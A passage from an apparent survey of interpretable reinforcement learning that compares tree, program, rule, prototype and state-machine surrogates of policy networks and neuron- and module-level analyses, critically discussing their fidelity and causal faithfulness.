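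The drone from the previous section has a battery level of 0.75 and a distance of 0.6. At first, the network's input shows only that both quantities lie between 0 and 1. If the network outputs the test "is the battery at most 0.8?", the answer is yes, and the battery's bounds become 0 and 0.8. The network might then test the distance or send the drone home. Since the same bounds always lead to the same output, anyone can write the policy as a tree by starting from the widest bounds, noting the test, and following both answers until each branch ends in a real action. The tree has 100% fidelity and no return gap.

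After every real action, the network's bounds return to their widest, which carry no information about how well the episode is going, so the network would learn nothing useful from the usual Q-learning update. Topin and colleagues therefore train a second network that estimates values from the full state. It guides the training, but the policy does not use it.

The directly trained trees were compared with VIPER's on three small tasks, with 50 runs for each method. In a task about making items in the right order, they had an average depth of about 4, against 5.7 to 6 for VIPER's, and almost the same return. In a driving task with potholes, they had higher returns than VIPER's at each depth limit. VIPER imitated a teacher that switched lanes to dodge potholes, which a shallow tree can't do well, while the directly trained trees used a lane with lower rewards but no potholes. The exactness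 applies only to networks trained in this way.

In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) find the best tree of a given size without a teacher. They do this by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no variables represent the input and threshold at each node and the action at each leaf. Other variables record how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the constraints force these to zero for any action the tree doesn't select. The solver maximises the expected return and, given enough time, proves that no tree of that size does better.

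They evaluated trees with at most seven tests on 13 tasks. Scores were scaled so that 0 is the return of random play and 1 is the return of the best policy of any size. With two hours per task, their trees did better than VIPER's in eight tasks, equalled them in three and did worse in two. The solver proved its tree optimal in seven tasks. On a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares, where the agent has to avoid holes and sometimes slips sideways, the solver's tree scored 0.68 and VIPER's 0.19. In tic-tac-toe, the largest task, the solver's tree scored 0.43 and VIPER's 0.80.

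Imitation can waste leaves in a small tree, as it did on the lake. The teacher often crosses the right-hand side, so VIPER used several leaves to copy its moves there. But the simple student never reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on its actual route. Vos and Verwer attribute VIPER's losses to this flaw, but it can't explain all of them. On a task built from the "exclusive or" function, VIPER scored 0.34 and the optimiser 1.00, and that function is notoriously hard for algorithms like CART, which choose one test at a time.

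The optimiser needs a complete table of states and transition probabilities, while VIPER needs only a simulator. The largest problem the optimiser was tested on had 2,424 states, and its solving time can grow exponentially with problem size. *SPOT* (2025) also optimises trees directly for return, without a teacher.

An option that takes less computation is to extract a large tree and then prune it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts from trees with up to 1,024 leaves and compares three ways to prune them. One limits the depth, and another stops splitting wherever a single action already dominates. Ringer and Tokic's own method runs the policy, counts how often the agent passes through each node, and removes the least visited nodes in batches. It then runs the pruned policy and accepts the cut only if the return stays above a limit.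 Otherwise, it halves the batch and tries again, until it has isolated the nodes needed to keep the return above that limit.

The method checks the return because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. It did best in most of the tasks, but the check measures only average return, so a cut can pass even if it makes the tree less like the network.

### Trees for several agents

Extraction is harder still for teams, because each agent's best action depends on what the others do. Milani and colleagues began with a direct extension of VIPER called IVIPER, which extracts one tree per agent while the other agents keep following their networks. The weights come from a Q-function that takes every agent's action as input, with the other agents' actions chosen by their networks. This suits cases where only one agent will use a tree. If the whole team switches, each tree has to act alongside other trees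 that were not present in its training.

MAVIPER, the paper's main proposal, trains the trees together. All the students play the training episodes together, and the trees then take turns growing by one level. Before choosing the next test for one agent's tree, the algorithm predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do in each recorded state, using temporary trees fitted to the data at the current nodes. It discards states where too few agents would act correctly, on the grounds that one agent's right action achieves little if its partners fail. The weights now average over the actions that the other agents might take.

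The difference shows in the game physical deception, in which two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which is the real one. Milani and colleagues tested trees of depth four against a range of opponents. IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes and MAVIPER's in 77%. Each MAVIPER defender mostly tested its position relative to one target, and the two usually focused on different targets, while both IVIPER defenders focused on the real one. Removing either of MAVIPER's two changes made the defenders worse.

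MAVIPER selects its training states so that the trees will work together, which could make them divide the targets between them even if the original networks divide the targets differently or not at all. Finding out what the networks do would take an intervention on them, such as moving one target and checking which defender responds.

This joint training is slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani et al., 2025) introduced HYDRAVIPER, which fits each agent's tree separately and coordinates the agents through their training data. It weights each state by the difference in the team's average Q-value between the teachers' joint action and the worst joint action, so all members of a team concentrate on the same critical states.

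HYDRAVIPER also reduces the amount of simulation needed in two ways. After the first round, it plays only enough new episodes to replace the states whose weights are close to zero, which leaves more episodes for later rounds, when the students are better. It then treats choosing the final trees from all the rounds' candidates as a multi-armed bandit problem. It gives more test episodes to candidates that have done well or have hardly been tested, so few go to clearly poor ones.

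Chen and colleagues tested trees of depth four on physical deception, on a navigation task in which three agents must cover three targets, and on simulated traffic lights in Cologne and Ingolstadt. Running times are in brackets.

| Task and measure | Teacher | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 (41 min) | 144.4 (353 min) | 144.5 (3 min) |
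| Physical deception: reward (higher is better) | 8.2 | 6.9 (34 min) | 7.7 (196 min) | 7.7 (20 min) |
| Cologne: queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 (564 min) | 25.9 (625 min) | 16.7 (228 min) |
| Ingolstadt: queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 (1,265 min) | 24.3 (978 min) | 19.8 (188 min) |

In navigation, HYDRAVIPER performed as well as MAVIPER and was about a hundred times faster. With a tenth of the simulated episodes, it still reduced the average queue in Ingolstadt to 21.9, in 108 minutes. Larger teams are harder because each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. Chen and colleagues therefore split a team into groups whose members strongly affect each other's Q-values. Splitting Ingolstadt's seven junctions into two groups reduced the number of joint actions from 1,944 to 72 in the larger group and nearly halved the running time, with similar results.

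A tree of depth four has at most 15 tests, and one of the Ingolstadt trees makes sense to a traffic engineer. It first checks the queue on a side street. If the queue is short, it mostly favours north–south traffic on the main road, and if it is long, it gives the side street's turning traffic more time. Deeper trees aren't as easy to understand. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted trees of depth 15 with plain CART and got about 1,800 tests per agent. It offers counts of the most frequently tested inputs as an audit trail (the distance to the nearest target accounts for 18% of tests), but these counts can't explain any particular decision.

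In Ingolstadt, queues were clearly shorter under HYDRAVIPER's trees than under the networks the trees were trained to imitate. This is useful to Chen and colleagues, who want to replace the networks with the trees, but it also means that the trees do not imitate the networks exactly.

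## Extracting programs, prototypes and state machines

Decision trees represent some policies awkwardly. A tree needs many small steps to approximate a smooth steering correction, and a tree that receives only the current state can't express a rule that depends on earlier events. Short programs, sets of local formulas and state machines can express such policies more compactly. Researchers usually fit these representations to a trained network's actions, as they do with trees, so the same doubts about fidelity arise.

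### Searching for a short program

In neurally directed program search (NDPS), a trained network guides the search for a program. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tested it mainly on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The user first defines a small programming language. The paper's language includes arithmetic, if-then-else, an operator that reads a sensor at a chosen time step, and an operator that adds up recent readings. The user then supplies a "sketch", a grammar that fixes the program's general shape but not its details. For TORCS, the sketch allowed programs that switch between PID controllers, which are standard in engineering and combine the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error.

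The search then runs as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a network to drive, and the network records a lap.
2. The algorithm lists program templates that fit the sketch, shorter ones first, and tunes their numbers to match the network's actions. It starts from the candidate that earns the most reward.
3. As in DAgger, the current program drives a lap and the network labels the new situations.
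4. The algorithm tries programs with a similar structure and keeps the one whose outputs are closest to the network's, summed over all the data.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reward stops improving.

Small changes to a program can change its reward erratically, so it is easier to search for a program whose actions are close to the network's than for one with a high reward. Without the network, the search found a slow program for the easier of two tracks, but in twelve hours it found none that could finish the harder one. Without the sketch, or without step 3, it found no program that could complete a lap on either track.

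One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator using only two of the 29 sensors, engine speed (RPM) and position on the track:

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − RPM) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous RPM − current RPM)

The target engine speed is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 elsewhere. An engineer can easily see that the program keeps the engine near a steady speed, slightly higher in the middle of the track.

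The programs drive differently from the networks, though. They lapped the easier track in 62 seconds and the harder one in 2:39, compared with 54 seconds and 1:50 for the networks. On the easier track, the program's steering varied less than a quarter as much as the network's. Verma and colleagues wanted a program with a high reward and used the network only as a guide, so they measured lap time and reward, not fidelity to the network. A planner who took the program as a description of the network would expect much gentler steering than the network produces.

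The programs also finished four tracks that were not used in training, while the networks crashed on all four. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly, rather than because they were programs. They halved the reward for forward speed and trained new networks. On the easier training track, 13 of 30 networks learned to finish, and about 70% to 75% of those also finished each of the two unseen tracks. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 learned to finish, but all four also finished both unseen tracks. The new networks' average lap times on the unseen tracks ranged from 8 seconds slower than the programs' to 33 seconds faster. Cautious driving therefore explains much of the difference, although most of the cautious networks never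 learned to complete a lap.

### Programs that people can edit

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that writes its surrogates as Python code. It first removes inputs that never change, which reduces the inputs for the Atari game Seaquest from 172 to 54. It then adds the difference between every pair of inputs, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's, and fits a tree of limited size using DAgger or VIPER's weighted version of it. Finally, it turns each test in the tree into an if-else statement and merges redundant branches. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks they imitated in six of eight Atari games. On simulated robots, they matched the networks for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper.

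Because the result is ordinary code, a person can change it without retraining. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for collecting them, and the original program brought a diver to the surface in only 18.6% of cases. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top that makes the submarine go up once it has a diver on board, which raised the figure to 98.5%.

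In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's vertical position where a person would expect the ball's. The two are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the program did well until it faced an opponent that stood still after each return. Replacing the opponent's position with the ball's in the code fixed this without hurting the program's performance in the normal game. But the code alone isn't enough to tell which position the *network* relies on, because either predicts its actions almost equally well in normal play. Testing the network against the opponent that stands still would help settle this.

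Kohler and colleagues also distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, an unusually clear test because the right answer is known. The expert applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. INTERPRETER's program reproduced these actions with 100% accuracy, and an agronomist approved of the inputs it emphasised. However, all five of the program's tests subtract something from a nitrogen reading, and only two involve the number of days. One of those two checks whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5. If someone altered the nitrogen reading but not the date, the program could change its recommendation while the expert would not, so the program is not causally faithful despite its perfect fidelity on the recorded states.

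### Rules that convert back into a network

Editing an INTERPRETER program leaves the original network as it was. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, designed a network that converts into logical rules and back again, so that a person can edit the rules and return them to the network. Its inputs run from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and each node computes

output = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + β), where β = δ × (largest |w| − sum of all |w|)

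The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The setting δ determines whether the node computes "and" or "or". For a node with two inputs, both with weight 6, setting δ to 1 makes β equal to 6 − 12 = −6. Two true inputs then give 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, which tanh turns into almost exactly 1, while one true and one false input give −6, or false, so the node computes "and". If δ is −1, then β is +6 and one true input is enough, so the node computes "or". The policy network has a layer of "and" nodes followed by a layer of "or" nodes, with one "or" node for each action.

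After training, the method removes connections that don't affect behaviour. It then sets each remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6, where a negative weight means "not", and reads the rules from these weights. Baugh and colleagues prove that, for policies that always choose the same action in a given state, translating between these rounded networks and their rules in either direction preserves the answers.

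Baugh and colleagues tested editing in a corridor with three doors, where the agent has to reach a goal square. They then changed the task so that the agent had to stop in front of the goal and operate it like a door. An ordinary network trained on the first task failed the second. Baugh and colleagues changed two lines of the extracted rules and converted them back into a network, which finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining. The comparison is a little unfair, since a person who understood the new task supplied the solution. The rules are short but not always natural. In one policy, the agent moves forward whenever there is a wall in the top right corner of its view, which works in this corridor but isn't how a person would explain the move.

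Rounding the weights is the weak step. In one case, three connections to an action had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33, and rounding made all of them 6. A minor consideration then counted as much as the main one, and the rules selected two actions at once. Of the 26 networks that learned the corridor task, 25 converted successfully. In a simplified blackjack game, which requires rules with probabilities, conversion lowered the win rate from 42.2% to 40.8%.

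This method also needs a specially built network. In a taxi task, Baugh and colleagues could not train one directly, so they distilled it from an ordinary network. The rules therefore describe the distilled network, which may differ from the ordinary one.

### Dividing the state space around prototypes

An exact description of a ReLU network has one linear formula per region and often thousands of regions. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) also use local linear formulas but aim for far fewer. Their surrogate is a list of prototype states, each with its own linear formula. To choose an action, it finds the prototype nearest to the current state and applies that prototype's formula. The states nearest to one prototype form a cell, and together the cells form a Voronoi diagram.

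For a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, one run produced three cells. The middle one covers the valley floor, and its formula is

force = −1.846 × position + 39.945 × velocity − 1.567

A person can follow this policy from start to finish. At position −0.5 and at rest, the force is 0.923 − 1.567 = −0.64, so the car backs up the left-hand slope. At the same position but moving right at 0.03, the force is +0.55, which adds to the car's momentum. A second cell covers the left-hand slope, and the third, which covers the climb to the goal on the right, applies full force to the right.

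The method starts with one cell and adds others where they seem most needed. It uses the critic, a second network that many training algorithms produce alongside the policy and that estimates the Q-function. Each round goes as follows:

1. Assign the recorded states to their nearest prototypes, and fit each cell's formula to the network's actions there.
2. In each cell, set aside the states that are more than a minimum distance from the prototype.
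3. Use the critic to estimate the return from the formula's action in each of these states, and keep the states with the lowest estimates.
4. Group those states into clusters, and make the centre of each cluster a new prototype.

The ranking in step 3 is questionable because it uses the estimated return rather than how much return the formula loses compared with the network. A state where every action leads to a poor result can therefore be given new cells even if the formula copies the network perfectly there. VIPER's weights avoid this problem by using the difference between two values.

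Deproost and colleagues compared this method with a version that places new prototypes at random. The figures are averages over 20 runs:

| Task | Return of the network | Return with critic (cells) | Return with random placement (cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation around a pit | 15.2 | 13.5 (3.6) | 13.4 (6.4) |
| Car in a valley | 93.7 | 90.8 (5.8) | 91.9 (14.4) |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 (55.9) | 160.8 (152.0) |
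| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 (116.7) | 195.1 (363.8) |

The critic reduces the number of cells by roughly half to two thirds. In the first three tasks, the returns are about the same as with random placement. In BipedalWalker, a task with a two-legged robot, the returns are clearly better but still well below the network's.

Counting cells underestimates how much there is to read. BipedalWalker has 24 inputs and four outputs, so each of the 117 cells needs 100 numbers for its formulas and 24 for its prototype, or about 14,500 in total. The cells' borders also depend on the units of measurement. The car's velocity never exceeds 0.07, so it hardly affects which prototype is nearest, and the three cells are just stretches of the track. Deproost and colleagues concede that the borders may be too complex to give any insight on their own.

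### State machines for policies with memory

Some policy networks are recurrent, meaning they carry a list of numbers, the memory, from one time step to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) convert such networks into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite number of states, each labelled with an action, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and observation. Here "state" means a condition of the memory, not a situation in the environment.

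The conversion has four steps:

1. **Quantise.** Train two small networks, one for the memory and one for the features that the network extracts from its observations. Each compresses its input into a code made of −1s, 0s and 1s, and then reconstructs the input from the code.
2. **Insert.** Put both into the recurrent network, so that everything passes through the codes. If the actions change, train the combined network to restore the original action probabilities.
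3. **Tabulate.** Run the combined network, give each distinct memory code and observation code its own symbol, and record every transition.
4. **Minimise.** Merge states that are interchangeable. If states A and B both mean "continue", and every observation leads from both to the same next state, the machine needs only one of them.

The machine comes from inside a slightly modified version of the network, unlike a separately trained tree. In small artificial tasks with a known answer, the extracted machine was usually correct. For six of seven standard test grammars, for example, the method recovered the smallest machine that recognises the grammar.

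In Atari games, minimisation greatly shrank the machines. One Pong machine went from 373 states and 372 observations to three states and ten observations, and still won 21–0. Each observation led to the same state whatever the previous state was, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong policy doesn't need memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway had only one observation symbol, so those policies ignored the screen. In Breakout, the network scored 773 but the best machine scored only 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press a button to continue, and the quantised network failed to press it because this situation was so rare in its training data.

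### How a minimised machine can mislead

A machine with three states is easy to read, but Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, could not interpret the states in machines extracted from recurrent policies. Screens that looked completely different to a person led to the same state. Minimisation merges states when this leaves the machine's actions unchanged, whether or not the states serve a similar purpose.

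Gaps in the table probably make this worse. A table for 373 states and 372 observations has about 139,000 entries, and most of these combinations never occur in play. The minimisation algorithm that both papers cite was made for incomplete tables and lets two states merge as long as none of their recorded entries conflict. States with little in common can therefore merge because no situation that would distinguish them came up in play.

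Danesh and colleagues start from the full machine instead. They collapse each unbranched chain of states into a single arrow and merge parallel arrows, which leaves only the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. Then they test whether each decision matters. They remove one branch at a time, send the machine down the most frequent branch instead, and make the cut permanent if the score holds up. These are some of their results:

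| Task | States in full machine | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | States in minimised machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 11 |
| Cart-pole | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| LunarLander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 |

In all seven Atari games studied, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of actions that worked without any information from the screen. In Pong, the key decision point came once per round and led into one of three loops. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and the policy could have won with any one of the loops.

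The minimised Pong machine had suggested a policy that reacts to the screen and needs no memory, but pruning produced an equally successful policy that needs only memory. We therefore can't tell from the score how the network plays. Danesh and colleagues compare the unpruned policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a shop according to whether the temperature is odd or even. The temperature affects the driver's choice, but an observer would be wrong to conclude that it matters for reaching the shop. The ball's position also affects the Pong network's actions, and a map of the pixels that influence them would highlight the ball, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network is tracking the ball in order to hit it.

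These games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions could always succeed. In versions with randomness, the machines consisted mostly of separate states for each episode and were hard to analyse. Observations did matter in the control tasks, which start from random positions. The pruned cart-pole machine mainly switches between pushing left and pushing right according to the pole's velocity and angle, which makes sense. The LunarLander machine kept 230 decision points, too many to explain concisely. The minimised version had only 19 states, but its return was 147, compared with 205 for the full machine.

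### Do running time and program size measure understanding?

Programs, cells and state machines are hard to compare by counting nodes. Running time depends on the software as well as on how much calculation a decision takes, so it is an imperfect common measure. Kohler and colleagues timed trees with 64 tests at 79 microseconds per decision in plain Python and 236 in a standard machine-learning library.

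*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, deals with this by "unfolding" every policy. The researchers write each policy as plain Python, with every multiplication, addition and comparison spelled out, and run them all on the same type of processor. They use the time per decision as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Without unfolding, policies of the same type had almost the same running time, even when one had many more parameters.

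They distilled about 40,000 policies: some 35,000 for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small ReLU networks. No type was best on every task. A small network gave the best combination of return and simplicity in LunarLander, by either proxy for simplicity, while a tree did in Pong. None of the policies could solve Seaquest, which had 180 inputs in this version. The two proxies could also rank policies differently. Trees ran faster than networks because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but a network with a similar number of parameters could be the shorter program.

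Kohler and colleagues did not test the proxies on people. They note that the results agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations, and with Lipton's warning about deep trees. This is weak support, because the two proxies can rank the same policies in opposite orders, so one or the other will agree with almost any finding.

The best direct evidence for using running time to measure the effort of simulating one decision comes from ordinary classifiers. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression or a very small neural network by hand, and then to say what the model would output if one input changed slightly. The researchers also counted the operations a computer needs for the same calculation. An answer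 five levels down a tree took 17 operations, and one ten levels down took 32. As the number of operations rose, people became slower and less accurate. However, the number of operations varied together with the type of model, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

Slack and colleagues describe six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in all, in which more complex sets of rules slowed people down but had no significant effect on their accuracy. In another study by Lage's group, the best measure of a tree's readability, such as its number of nodes or average path length, varied between datasets. Ringer and Tokic, who used the number of leaves as their measure when pruning trees, say that controlled user studies are still needed to validate it.

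Kohler and colleagues' two proxies also don't take into account what the inputs mean. A test on the unnamed "feature 13" in Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man tree takes as long to run as a test on a lander's vertical speed, and the fertiliser program is short and fast even though it subtracts days from nitrogen. People also don't always learn more from a smaller program, as the minimised Pong machine showed.

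## Finding neurons, modules and features inside the network

The program that Kohler and colleagues extracted for Pong used the opponent's position, but its code could not show whether the network did too. To answer such questions, researchers look inside the network for parts a person can understand: single neurons, modules made up of many neurons, and features, which are patterns of activity spread across a layer.

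At each scale, it is fairly easy to show that a part of the network is active when some concept is present, such as a lander's leg touching the ground. Like a probe's success, this is only a correlation, and testing causal faithfulness requires intervening on the part itself. Damaging almost any active part makes the agent perform worse, so an intervention is evidence that the part represents the concept only if behaviour changes in the way we would expect from that concept.

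### Matching neurons to concepts

To label neurons, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of simple yes-or-no concepts, such as "the player's cards total 17". The method then has three steps:

1. Run the network on 10,000 states and record where each neuron's value is above zero, which counts as active.
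2. Score each concept against each neuron with the Jaccard similarity. This is the number of states in which the neuron is active and the concept is true, divided by the number in which at least one of these holds.
3. Combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not", keep the ten best combinations, and repeat, up to a length of five concepts.

If a neuron is active in 100 states and a concept is true in 110, with 95 states in common, the score is 95/115, or 0.83.

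Jiang and colleagues applied this to the last hidden layer of a DQN that plays a simplified blackjack. To check the labels, they changed the cards so that the concept became false, and recorded the neuron's value and the network's action:

| Neuron | Best-matching concept | Jaccard score | Change to the cards | Neuron's value | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player's total is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | Total from 20 to 14 | 2.04 to −1.03 | Stick to hit |
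| 13 | Player's total is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | Total from 6 to 17 | 2.04 to −6.89 | Hit to stick |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | Dealer's card from 9 to 5 | 1.07 to −0.92 | Hit to stick |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the concepts capture the network's decision-making logic. Their test is too weak to support this conclusion, because changing the cards changes every neuron that responds to cards. Any competent player sticks on 20 and hits on 14, so the action would probably have changed even if neuron 28 had no influence. A test of the neuron would keep the cards the same and set the neuron to zero.

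The published weights allow a partial estimate of the effect of removing a neuron. Neuron 28 adds 0.371 times its value to the score for sticking and 0.157 times its value to the score for hitting. With a total of 20, its value is 2.04, so it favours sticking by 2.04 × 0.214, or about 0.44. Removing it would change the action only if the score for sticking exceeded the score for hitting by less than 0.44, and the paper doesn't give that difference. Neuron 17 favours hitting by only about 0.12.

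The same problem affects the LunarLander results. One neuron matched "either leg is touching the ground", and another matched a formula with five conditions on position, speed and angle. When Jiang and colleagues moved the lander from right of centre to left, the second neuron switched off and the network fired a different engine. But the move also changed the input to the rest of the network.

### Measuring how well neurons separate situations

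A list of concepts written in advance can miss what the network has learned. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, derive the concepts from the neurons instead. For each neuron, they fit a small decision tree that predicts the neuron's value from the state. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf describes a situation, such as "the pendulum is on the left and swinging clockwise". VIPER also uses decision trees, but fits them to imitate the whole policy rather than a single neuron.

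A representation is disentangled if each neuron responds to one kind of situation and no other neuron duplicates it. Wang and colleagues measure this mainly with the mutual information gap. The mutual information between a neuron and a situation is how much knowing the neuron's value reduces uncertainty about whether the situation holds. The gap is the difference in mutual information between the most informative neuron and the second most informative, as a share of the total uncertainty, with a correction for situations that overlap. A gap of 1 would mean that one neuron fully determines whether the situation holds and the others provide no information about it.

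They compared six types of small network on a pendulum, HalfCheetah and a simulated car that steers from camera images. Neural circuit policies, a type of recurrent network with few connections, had the largest average gaps on all three tasks, at 0.37, 0.22 and 0.39. The other types' averages were between 0.14 and 0.31. Even the best networks were therefore far from having one neuron per situation.

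Wang and colleagues trained a second tree to infer the situation from a neuron's value, since a deployed robot may not have access to the true state. This worked poorly. For neural circuit policies, only 47% to 60% of the conditions the tree inferred were true of the actual state. In a small study, people saw the camera image and the inferred conditions, then guessed which of two steering angles the car would choose. They were right 65% of the time for neural circuit policies and 60% for the other networks.

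Some neurons were still useful as warning signals. In HalfCheetah, one neuron took very low values when the body was about to flip forwards. When it did, the reward was above average at the next step (7.1 against 5.4) but well below average three steps later (5.0 against 6.7). This is a correlation, but the neuron can be a useful warning signal without causing the flip.

The driving network provides an actual intervention. According to the trees, two of its eight neurons mainly tracked the car's speed, which matters little for staying in lane, and the values of a third had no clear relation to the state. Wang and colleagues predicted that the car could do without these three. When they removed them one at a time, it still completed 97% to 100% of its route without crashing. Removing any one of the other five reduced this to between 3% and 29%. The trees therefore helped to identify the unimportant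 neurons. The experiment did not test whether the important ones do what their trees suggest, for example whether a neuron associated with drifting to the right is what steers the car back. (This network learned from recorded driving, not by reinforcement learning.)

Experiments can also identify neurons that a policy depends on without showing what those neurons represent, as in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the Pong agents it studied, only a small share of the neurons in one layer were active. Keeping just those neurons preserved the agents' play in all six cases, and removing them reduced it to random play.

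### Training a network to form modules

Soligo and colleagues give up on single neurons and look for modules, groups of neurons that are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest. To encourage such groups, they penalise long connections during training. They place the neurons on a plane, with the layers one unit apart and each layer one unit wide, and charge for every connection according to its weight w and length d:

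penalty = λ × sum of log((d − 0.95) × |w| + 1)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A connection that runs straight to the next layer has length 1, and a diagonal one, from corner to corner, has length 1.41. For a weight of 2, the penalty is 0.10 on the straight connection and 0.66 on the diagonal one. Because of the logarithm, the penalty is lower when the same total weight is spread over fewer connections. Two diagonal weights of 1 have a combined penalty of 0.76, more than the single diagonal weight of 2, whereas a penalty proportional to size would be the same for both. During training, the algorithm also swaps the positions of neurons within a layer whenever this lowers the total penalty, which can shorten useful connections. It then deletes the weakest connections and continues training without the penalty.

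Soligo and colleagues tested this with PPO in three small grid worlds based on Minigrid, a set of simple test environments. In the first, the agent must reach the correct one of two keys. In the second, it must reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third is a 3D version of the second. The inputs are the positions of objects relative to the agent. The return is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the average return equals the success rate.

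### Detecting the modules

The Louvain algorithm is the standard tool for finding groups in a network. It moves nodes between groups to maximise the amount by which connections inside groups exceed what random wiring would produce. It makes two kinds of error on policy networks. An input often connects to many neurons in the first layer, and the algorithm wrongly groups these as a separate module. And because neurons connect only to adjacent layers, the algorithm tends to split a module that runs through the whole network into several pieces.

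The extended version first groups the non-input neurons, then assigns each input to the group it is most strongly connected to. Next, it merges neighbouring groups as long as this raises the sum of two scores, isolation and correlation alignment. Isolation is the share of a group's total connection weight that stays inside the group. Correlation alignment measures how well the groups match a second grouping, based on which neurons are active at the same times. At a medium penalty, the changes raised average isolation from 0.70 to 0.92 and alignment from 0.28 to 0.57. Some improvement was guaranteed because the merging step maximises these two scores, so a separate test is needed to show whether the groups are meaningful.

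### Disabling a module

The modules turned out to correspond to directions of movement. The vertical positions of objects fed into the "up" and "down" actions, for example, and the horizontal positions into "left" and "right". To test this, Soligo and colleagues disabled one module at a time by setting all its weights to −50, and ran 10,000 episodes:

| Network | Module disabled | Moves along its axis, before and after | Return, before and after |
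|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles | Forward/backward | 36% to 6% | 0.77 to 0.40 |
| 3D obstacles | Left/right | 43% to 6% | 0.77 to 0.45 |
| 3D obstacles | Up/down | 21% to 6% | 0.77 to 0.53 |
| Keys, strong penalty | Up/down | 51% to 2% | 0.94 to 0.35 |
| Keys, strong penalty | Left/right | 49% to 3% | 0.94 to 0.39 |
| Keys, weak penalty | Up/down | 50% to 5% | 0.99 to 0.40 |
| Keys, weak penalty | Left/right | 50% to 28% | 0.99 to 0.16 |

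This is stronger evidence than the blackjack test because the intervention acts on the module itself and changes specific behaviour. Disabling the up/down module mostly stops up and down moves. However, each module includes the outputs for its own actions, and forcing large negative weights on those outputs is likely to suppress the actions whatever the rest of the module computes. The wiring is more convincing because, with a strong penalty, the modules in the obstacle tasks shared no connections, so the scores for "left" and "right" could depend only on the inputs to their own module.

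Soligo and colleagues also argue that the remaining modules still make sound decisions, because the share of moves that ended in failure did not rise in the obstacle tasks. But the agent made many more moves per episode, and removing the forward/backward module raised the share of episodes that ended without success from 23% to 60%.

Reversing the sign of a module's weights usually did more harm than disabling it, because the agent then moved the wrong way. In the 3D network, returns fell to between 0.09 and 0.39. The weakly penalised key network was an exception, with returns of 0.49 and 0.57, both higher than with the same modules disabled.

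### A penalty that changes the policy

The penalty makes the network easier to read partly by changing the policy it learns. By the time modules appeared, the average return had fallen by 11.4% in the obstacle task, 12.5% in its 3D version and 0.8% in the key task, and about nine tenths of the parameters had gone. As the penalty increased, the networks for the obstacle tasks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, until they responded only to the goal. An accurate diagram of such a network would describe an agent that ignores obstacles. Training with the penalty also produces a new network, so, like training a tree directly, it wouldn't explain an ordinary network that someone already has.

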